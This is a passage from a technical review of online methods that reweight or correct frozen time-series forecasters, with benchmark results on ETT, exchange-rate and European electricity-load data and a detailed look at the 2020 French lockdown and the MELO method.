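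**The sampling rate** also seems to matter. The four ETT datasets come from only two transformers. ETTh1 and ETTh2 have hourly readings, while ETTm1 and ETTm2 have readings every 15 minutes. All four studies found larger average gains on the 15-minute data. The figures below are average reductions for foundation models, in MASE for ELF and in MSE for the others:

| | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | ETTm2 |
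|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELF | 4% | 2% | 15% | 11% |
| ORCA | 3% | 0% | 10% | 11% |
| ECHO | 5% | 6% | 10% | 9% |
| Three experts | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

ORCA's gains may be larger on 15-minute data partly because a horizon of 96 steps covers only one day, compared with four days for hourly data. This can't be the whole explanation, because ORCA lowered MSE by 12% on ETTm1 at a horizon of three and a half days (336 steps), but by 3% on ETTh1 at a horizon of four days (96 steps).

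The amount of data is a more likely reason. The same calendar period contains four times as many 15-minute readings as hourly ones, so the learner has more examples. The frozen model's 520-value input window also covers about three weeks of hourly data but less than five and a half days of 15-minute data, which is too short to contain a full weekly cycle. A learner trained on a longer history can supply the missing weekly pattern. None of the studies varied the sampling rate separately from the window length, so this explanation is untested.

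The learner also needs **enough data** to fit. The exchange rates are daily, so their history is short, and they produced many of the worst results: ELF's 14% loss on TimesFM 2.5, the 65% loss from Kim and colleagues' online corrector, and the 23% loss when that corrector had only 120 forecasts for its first fit. Short history is probably not the only cause, since exchange rates are also notoriously hard to predict. But Kim and colleagues' static corrector, fitted on the much longer training portion, lowered the MSE on exchange rates for all four frozen forecasters.

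### Blending and replacement

The largest gains tend to come when nearly all the weight moves to the online learner and the learner in effect replaces the frozen forecast. When two good forecasts both keep substantial weight, the combination is a blend, and their errors can partly cancel.

Kim and colleagues show this on four datasets with two very simple frozen forecasters, one that repeats the value from a season earlier and one that uses exponential smoothing. The three-expert combination reduced their MSE by 21% to 91%, with at least 98.9% of the weight on the online corrector in every case. The static corrector alone reduced it by at most 13%, because it can move a forecast only a limited distance. Hungary is a similar case, with essentially no weight left on the published load forecast.

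A corrector starts from the frozen forecast, so its output can keep useful information from it even when the corrector gets all the weight. Giving all the weight to a parallel forecaster such as ELF's discards the larger frozen model's forecast completely.

A company may keep the forecaster frozen because it has already validated the model, but once a corrector has changed most of the forecast, that validation is weak evidence of the quality of the forecast people receive. If the frozen forecaster's weight stays near zero for months, it may also be worth looking for a better frozen forecaster. The online learner could then correct the smaller errors that remain.

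A large gain does not always mean that the combination has replaced the published forecast. In Italy, the published forecast kept only 9% of the weight, but most of the rest went to the static corrector, which can change the forecast only slightly. Judging how much the forecast has changed therefore requires the average size of the correction as well as the weight.

### How far to trust the benchmarks

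Apart from the load forecasts, the main results cover 242 cases but only 11 datasets. Four of those are the ETT datasets, which come from two electrical transformers and were used in all four studies. Many cases differ only in the frozen model or the horizon, so they share outcomes and often the same difficult weeks. When Kim and colleagues repeated their ranking test with each dataset counted once, only the difference between the three-expert combination and the frozen forecaster remained clear. The studies are also not fully independent, as two of ORCA's authors worked on ECHO.

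Overlap with pretraining data could instead make the measured gains too small, because a learner has less to improve when the foundation model has already seen the benchmark. If so, the method might gain more on a company's private data.

On some series, improving the frozen forecast may be the wrong goal. Kim and colleagues report a MASE above 1 on ETTh2 for DLinear and PatchTST, with or without any of their corrections, and conclude that a practitioner would not use these forecasts. On exchange rates, nearly every score was above 7, which they call far from competitive.

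The exchange-rate scores look worse than they are because their MASE divides the error of forecasts up to 96 days ahead by the average change from one day to the next. If exchange rates followed a random walk, in which each day's change is independent of the past, repeating the last known rate would have a MASE of about 6.6. A score of 7 is therefore slightly worse than that simple rule, not seven times worse. This mismatch in time spans affects ETTh2 less, because its denominator compares values one day apart and its forecasts reach four days ahead.

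Even so, a user forecasting exchange rates should compare the combination with a forecast that repeats the last known rate before installing it. Dai and colleagues also trained three simple alternatives, the networks DLinear, PatchTST and iTransformer, on each dataset. On exchange rates, all three had an average MSE of 0.0029, lower than any of the five foundation models achieved even with ORCA's correction. Over all eight datasets, however, the foundation models with ORCA averaged 0.106 and the best trained network 0.125. That comparison favours the foundation models, because they received 520 past values as input and the trained networks only 96.

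## What happens when the regime changes

A forecaster trained in advance is most likely to fail when there is a regime change, a lasting change in how the series behaves. For example, the load might drop from 55 GW to 47 GW while the frozen forecaster keeps predicting 55 GW. How much adaptive weights can help depends on which forecasters fail and for how long.

If the online learner adapts to the drop and predicts 47.5, one expert is still accurate and the weights only have to shift toward it. ELF's linear model, for example, forecasts around the mean of the last 520 values, so a drop in hourly load is fully reflected in that mean after about three weeks. The combination loses accuracy only while the learner and the weights adjust.

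If the online learner predicts 53 GW, both forecasts are too high, and every weighted average of them misses by at least 6 GW. A better forecast has to be lower than both, which requires an added constant or weights that don't sum to one.

If the load returns to 55 GW after a few weeks, the weights may have only just adapted to the lower level, and the combination is then wrong again. Late outcomes make this worse. With a horizon of 96 steps, a change that lasts fewer than 96 steps ends before the complete outcome of any forecast issued during it is known.

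### The French lockdown

France's first COVID-19 lockdown began on 17 March 2020 and lasted 56 days. Electricity use fell sharply, and its daily pattern became more like a Saturday's. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) reports that the error of load forecasting models rose from its usual level of about 1% to about 5% in the first few weeks.

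These were generalized additive models (GAMs), which add up one smooth curve for each input, such as temperature or the time of year. The curves described how people used electricity before the lockdown. Obst and colleagues froze the curves and gave each one an adjustable multiplier, so they only had to update about ten numbers instead of the whole model.

They updated the multipliers with a Kalman filter. After each observation, the filter computes

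new multipliers = old multipliers + gain × latest forecast error.

The gain is large when the filter's estimates of the multipliers are uncertain. Normally the filter adds a little uncertainty at each step, because the multipliers may drift. At the start of the lockdown, Obst and colleagues made a single large increase in uncertainty so that the next few errors could change the estimates a lot. This works only if someone specifies when the change happened.

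Because Italy had locked down about a week earlier, they could also correct the French model before any French lockdown data existed, by adjusting it to match the changes in Italian demand. They report errors close to those before the pandemic, and a further improvement from a weighted average of the adapted models.

In *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, de Vilmarest and Goude (2021) forecast load 16 to 40 hours ahead for an undisclosed location in early 2021. They froze the curves of a GAM and all but the last layer of a small neural network, and adapted only the final coefficients. One version had a break set by hand at 1 March 2020. Another didn't need a known break date because it used VIKING, a filter that also estimates from the data how fast the coefficients are changing.

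Two other parts of the winning entry are relevant to shared errors. De Vilmarest and Goude fitted a small model to the last 24 hourly errors available and added its prediction to the forecast. This cut the unadapted neural network's mean absolute error by 57% in the competition period, a far larger reduction than before the pandemic. They also added high and low quantiles of the adapted forecasts as extra experts, which widens the range of forecasts a convex combination can produce.

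VIKING is still in use. De Vilmarest and colleagues ran it on each of the three French load forecasts whose plain average was hard to beat. Each forecast had therefore adapted before the averaging, which may be one reason the weights mattered so little there.

### How MELO works

A filter like VIKING estimates how fast to adapt. MELO, the method Wang, Goude and Yao (2026) present in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, instead runs forecasters with many adaptation speeds at once and combines them according to their past losses. They tested it on French load from January 2019 to January 2021.

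Seven models, trained on data from 2012 to 2018 and then frozen, forecast the next day's average load. One repeats yesterday's load. The others are a ridge regression, a GAM, two ensembles of decision trees (XGBoost and LightGBM) and two neural networks (a ResNet and an FT-Transformer).

On top of these are 16 least-squares experts. Each one forecasts

*a* + *c*₁ × frozen₁ + *c*₂ × frozen₂ + … + *c*₇ × frozen₇.

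The coefficients can be negative and don't have to sum to one. If all seven forecasts are 8 GW too high, an intercept *a* of −8 corrects them. If they are all 10% too high, smaller coefficients do the same. With a single frozen forecaster, each least-squares expert would simply shift and rescale the forecast.

Each expert's coefficients minimize the sum of its past squared errors plus a small ridge penalty. An error from *k* days earlier counts *γ*ᵏ times as much as the latest one. The experts differ only in *γ*, which determines a nominal memory of *h* = 1/(1 − *γ*) days. Fifteen have memories from 20 to 5,000 days, each about 1.5 times as long as the one before. The last has *γ* = 1, so it weights all past errors equally.

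MLpol then averages all 23 forecasts, seven frozen and 16 adapted. MELO uses a simpler version of the rule, with the gradient trick but without a separate learning rate for each expert. The final average is still convex, but some of its experts can now lie outside the range of the frozen forecasts.

When the day's load arrives, MELO updates the coefficients and the weights but leaves the frozen models unchanged. Processing all 746 test days took less than ten seconds on a desktop computer.

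### Short and long memory

An expert with only an intercept illustrates the trade-off in choosing a memory. Suppose the frozen forecasts are unbiased for years and then become too high by a fixed amount. The table gives the share of this bias that remains after the intercept has adapted for one and four weeks. The last column gives the squared error that the same memory adds in calm periods, as a percentage of the daily noise variance.

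| Nominal memory | Bias left after 1 week | Bias left after 4 weeks | Extra MSE in calm periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 70% | 24% | 2.6% |
| 100 days | 93% | 75% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 days | 99% | 97% | 0.05% |

MELO's experts estimate eight coefficients, so their added error in calm periods is roughly eight times what it would be with one. For the 20-day expert, that would be about 20%. Before the lockdown, its MSE was 27% higher than that of the best least-squares expert.

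Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the 2022 survey of forecast combinations) prove a bound with the same trade-off. Take any sequence of coefficients, which may change from day to day, as the comparator. Let *P* be the total distance its coefficients move over *T* days, and let *d* be the number of coefficients. Then

expert's total loss ≤ comparator's total loss + *C*₁ *dT*/*h* + *C*₂ *hP* + smaller terms.

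A longer memory reduces the loss from noisy coefficients, which is the *dT*/*h* term, but increases the loss from reacting late, which is the *hP* term. The two terms balance when *h* is proportional to √(*dT*/*P*), so the best memory is half as long if the best coefficients move four times as far, and the longest memory is best if they never move.

Nobody knows *P* in advance, but the memories on MELO's list are spaced by a constant factor, so one of them is always close to the best length if that length is between 20 and 5,000 days. The bound for the full method is therefore nearly as good as the bound for the right memory, apart from an added term that grows with √*T*. The full method's bound also limits how much worse MELO can be than the best frozen forecaster.

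The proof requires the data and the coefficients to stay within known limits, and each outcome to arrive before the next forecast. It compares MELO with the best single memory for the entire period, so it doesn't guarantee that the weights will move to a short memory during a lockdown and back to a long one afterwards.

### Errors before, during and after the lockdown

The table gives root mean squared errors in megawatts. "Plain aggregation" means MLpol applied to the seven frozen forecasts alone. TabICL is a foundation model for tabular data. Wang and colleagues reran it every day with all earlier days as examples.

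| | Before (441 days) | Lockdown (56 days) | After (249 days) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAM, the best frozen forecaster overall | 947 | 3,201 | 1,076 | 1,298 |
| Plain aggregation | 691 | 2,453 | 907 | 1,004 |
| Best single least-squares expert, chosen in hindsight | 658 | 1,168 | 585 | 687 |
| MELO | 623 | 1,086 | 579 | 656 |
| VIKING and the frozen forecasts, weighted by MLpol | 634 | 1,185 | 600 | 680 |
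| TabICL | 670 | 2,944 | 687 | 1,036 |
| TabICL with an index of government restrictions | 668 | 1,133 | 699 | 723 |

MELO's overall error was 34.7% lower than plain aggregation's, or 57% lower in MSE. The reduction in error was 9.8% before the lockdown, 55.7% during it and 36.1% afterwards. The 56 lockdown days accounted for about 63% of the total reduction in squared error.

Before the lockdown, plain aggregation beat all seven of its experts. During the lockdown, the six trained models had errors between 3,117 and 4,411 MW, and the best frozen forecaster was the one that repeats yesterday's load, at 2,626 MW. Before the lockdown, that forecaster had been by far the worst, at 3,919 MW. Plain aggregation could move weight to it, but that reduced the aggregate's error only to 2,453 MW. Adding more kinds of frozen model made little difference because they all failed at the same time.

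MELO's weights shifted in the same way. The combined weight of the GAM, the tree ensembles and the neural networks fell from 41.3% before the lockdown to 2.4% during it, while the weight on yesterday's load rose from 0.5% to 9.7%. The least-squares experts had the other 87.9% during the lockdown, half of it on those with nominal memories under 100 days.

After the lockdown, the combined weight of the five trained models recovered only to 12.0%. This low weight was partly justified because the tree ensembles were still much less accurate than before, but the GAM's error was back within 14% of its earlier level. The best nominal memory changed with the regime, from about 1,000 days before the lockdown to 44 days during it and 3,400 days afterwards. MELO kept its slow experts running throughout, so it could shift weight back to them without relearning anything.

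ELF would have had more difficulty with a change of this length. With hourly data, its weights would have updated only six or seven times in 56 days, and the fast weight would still have depended on losses from the lockdown for about six weeks after the lockdown ended.

### What the lockdown test supports

Most of MELO's gain came from letting the forecast fall outside the range of the frozen models' forecasts. A single least-squares expert had an overall error of 687 MW, although Wang and colleagues chose its memory after seeing the results. Using many memories lowered the error by another 5%, but the range for that improvement, estimated by resampling the test days, just includes zero. The extra memories clearly helped before and during the lockdown but not after it.

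The memory lengths also shouldn't be taken too literally. In the lockdown, the expert with a nominal memory of 5,000 days had an error of 1,446 MW, compared with 3,212 MW for the one that never forgets. Forgetting alone can hardly explain such a difference, because in March 2020 the 5,000-day expert still gave the first test days, more than 14 months earlier, about 92% of their original weight.

A more likely explanation is the small amount of uncertainty that MELO adds to each expert's coefficients every day, as in a Kalman filter. The amount is proportional to 1 − *γ*, so it is zero for the expert that never forgets. Wang and colleagues added this step, which the theorem doesn't cover, for numerical stability and responsiveness, and they chose the amount using 2018 data.

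MELO's overall error was 3.6% lower than VIKING's, a difference that resampling supports, but the lockdown was too short to show which did better during it. Another filter, which runs at several speeds internally, shifted to a faster one on the first day of the lockdown, but it still had an error of 1,277 MW over the period when combined with the frozen forecasts.

Information about the cause of the change helped much more. TabICL alone had almost as large an error as the GAM during the lockdown, but giving it an index of government restrictions cut that error from 2,944 to 1,133 MW. When Wang and colleagues added the resulting forecast to MELO, both as an expert and as an input to the least-squares experts, the lockdown error fell to 896 MW. The index changed with the restrictions, while an online learner can adjust only after errors occur.

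Wang and colleagues also tried MELO on food-delivery times and station temperatures, where it improved on plain aggregation by only 0.24% and 0.30%. The frozen models' errors had an average correlation of 0.97 to 0.98 on these tasks, compared with 0.43 for French load. They conclude that large gains need both a changing series and forecasters that make different errors.

Another test suggests that a changing series can be enough for MELO to reduce error, which is encouraging for systems with only one frozen model. When MELO had just one frozen forecaster at a time, the average error over the seven choices fell from about 1,890 to 1,320 MW. There were no other forecasters' errors to offset, so this gain came from shifting and rescaling the forecasts.

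The test was also limited to one country and one severe change, and it used actual temperatures in place of weather forecasts. Each outcome was known before the next forecast, so the test didn't cover the delayed feedback that comes with long horizons. It included no time series foundation model. Such a model would probably have handled the drop better than the GAM, because its input would soon have included the lower loads.

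### A pool that keeps growing

MELO fixes its list of experts before the stream begins. *Adapting to Non-stationarity with Growing Expert Ensembles* (Shalizi, Klinkner and colleagues, 2011) adds experts during the stream. Its method divides time into equal periods and, at the end of each one, fits a new expert using only that period's data. The expert then keeps updating on all later data.

After ten periods, the oldest expert has been trained on the whole history and the newest only on the latest period. If the series changed abruptly six periods ago, one expert has been trained on almost no data from before the change. Nobody has to detect the change or know when it happened. A frozen forecaster could stay in such a pool permanently as another expert.

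Fixed-share sets the weights, so a new expert starts with a small share and an old expert's weight never drops to zero. Keeping some weight on the old expert matters if the old regime returns. Shalizi and colleagues point out that a minimum share drastically shortens the time an existing model needs to regain its weight.

A regret bound has been proved against the best sequence of experts with a limited number of switches. The regret per round shrinks towards zero on a long stream, even though the pool of experts keeps growing, but the bound is loose on a short stream. One example uses 252 quarterly growth rates of the US economy, with a new expert every four years and up to 15 switches. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the bound allows a total excess loss of about 111, or 0.44 per quarter.

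The measured result was much better than that. The pool's accumulated loss stayed close to the loss of a more flexible model, which Shalizi and colleagues fitted to the whole series, including data from after each forecast.

The length of the periods involves the same trade-off as MELO's memory. A four-year period is too long to respond to a 56-day lockdown, but it is also short for the model, which has to estimate at least 12 coefficients from 16 quarters. With daily data and a new expert every two weeks, the pool could have responded during the lockdown, but it would have had more than 50 experts after two years.

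### Adding the recent average error

The simplest way to remove an error that all forecasters share is to add the average of recent errors to the forecast. Economists call this **intercept correction** and have long used it after sudden shifts in the level of a series.

If the forecast has a steady bias *b* and its remaining errors have variance *s*², adding the average of *n* independent past errors to the forecast removes *b*² from the MSE and adds *s*²/*n*. This correction helps when *b*² is larger than *s*²/*n*. But errors from overlapping forecasts are far from independent. If 200 of them contain as much information as five independent ones, the correction adds 20% to the error variance.

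The 200-forecast average that Kim and colleagues tested fits this pattern. It made forecasts worse in all 28 benchmark cases, where consecutive forecasts overlap heavily. Among the seven daily load forecasts, it worsened only Denmark's, by 23%. It cut Hungary's MSE by more than 70%, compared with 57% for the three-expert combination.

A version that gave more weight to recent errors also made forecasts worse on every benchmark case. For Denmark, it raised the MSE by 1,441%, the worst result in the study.

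An average over 200 days also responds badly to a temporary change. Suppose a lockdown makes an otherwise unbiased daily forecast too high by a fixed amount for 56 days. By the end of the lockdown, only 28% of the errors in the average come from that period, so the correction removes at most about a quarter of the bias. The correction then stays in place for months after the lockdown, making good forecasts too low.

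During the lockdown, the correction removes 25% of the original total squared bias for the whole episode. It adds most of that back afterwards, leaving a net reduction of 2%. A 14-day average would reduce the total by about 81%, but it would add noise equal to 7% of the error variance every day, including in the years without a lockdown.

This makes intercept correction an obvious candidate for adaptive weighting, which could give it weight only where it works. Kim and colleagues added it as a fourth expert. The combination's average reduction in MSE on the load forecasts rose from 13.7% to 20.9%, more than intercept correction achieved alone. But the worst benchmark case went from 0.15% to 0.47% worse than the frozen forecaster, and in Denmark the warm start turned a small gain into the 5% loss described earlier.

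Kim and colleagues kept the three-expert version because they mainly wanted to avoid making any forecast much worse. An operator who cares more about the average over many zones might reasonably choose the fourth expert.

### When the outcomes are revised

A shared error can also come from the data. Grid operators' provisional load figures differ from the settled ones by an average of 0.6% in Hungary and 9.4% in Italy. A system that learns from the provisional figures adapts quickly, but to slightly wrong figures.

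Kim and colleagues measured the consequences by scoring the same forecasts against both sets of figures and then retraining on the settled figures. The table lists the zones by size of revision and gives all changes in MSE relative to the published forecast.

| Zone | Average revision | Trained and scored on provisional | Trained on provisional, scored on settled | Trained on settled (30 days late), scored on settled | Fixed ratio, scored on settled |
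|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 0.6% | −57.3% | −53.2% | −46.9% | +33.4% |
| Portugal | 2.2% | −2.4% | −0.1% | −9.2% | −12.7% |
| Croatia | 2.6% | −0.3% | −0.6% | −15.7% | −4.4% |
| Belgium | 3.2% | −0.1% | +0.2% | −6.5% | −9.0% |
| Denmark | 3.9% | −0.5% | +0.4% | −11.2% | +66.4% |
| Germany | 5.9% | −25.0% | −25.0% | −43.7% | −38.7% |
| Italy | 9.4% | −10.1% | +6.2% | −50.3% | −81.8% |

In Italy, a 10.1% gain became a 6.2% loss. The correctors had learned to move the forecast towards the provisional load, which took it further from the settled load. The static corrector alone also went from a 9.8% gain to a 6.9% loss, so the weights didn't cause the reversal. The weights couldn't fix it either, because every expert's error shifts by the same amount when the figures change.

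Training on the settled figures restored the gain in all seven zones, even with a 30-day delay. In Italy the gain was far larger than before, which suggests that the published forecast differs from the settled load in a regular way that a corrector can learn. If the settled figures had been available at once, the gain there would have been 68%. The delay reduced the gain by 6 to 18 percentage points in Hungary, Germany and Italy, and by less than 3 elsewhere. Settled figures can take 90 days to arrive, but too little data remained to test that delay.

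The last column comes from a much simpler method, which Kim and colleagues added after seeing the other results. For each hour of the day, it multiplies the published forecast by the past ratio of settled to provisional load. In Italy the ratio was stable, and the simpler method easily beat the adaptive combination. In Denmark the ratio had changed by three percentage points since the training period, which raised the MSE by 66%. An operator with a long record of revisions can check how stable the ratio has been before choosing between the two methods.

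Epidemic data have both difficulties, because health agencies revise their counts repeatedly and outbreaks change the regime. Kim and colleagues say disease surveillance and commodity markets would be the most informative next tests of their method. The load data had only one kind of revision and no change as abrupt as a lockdown.
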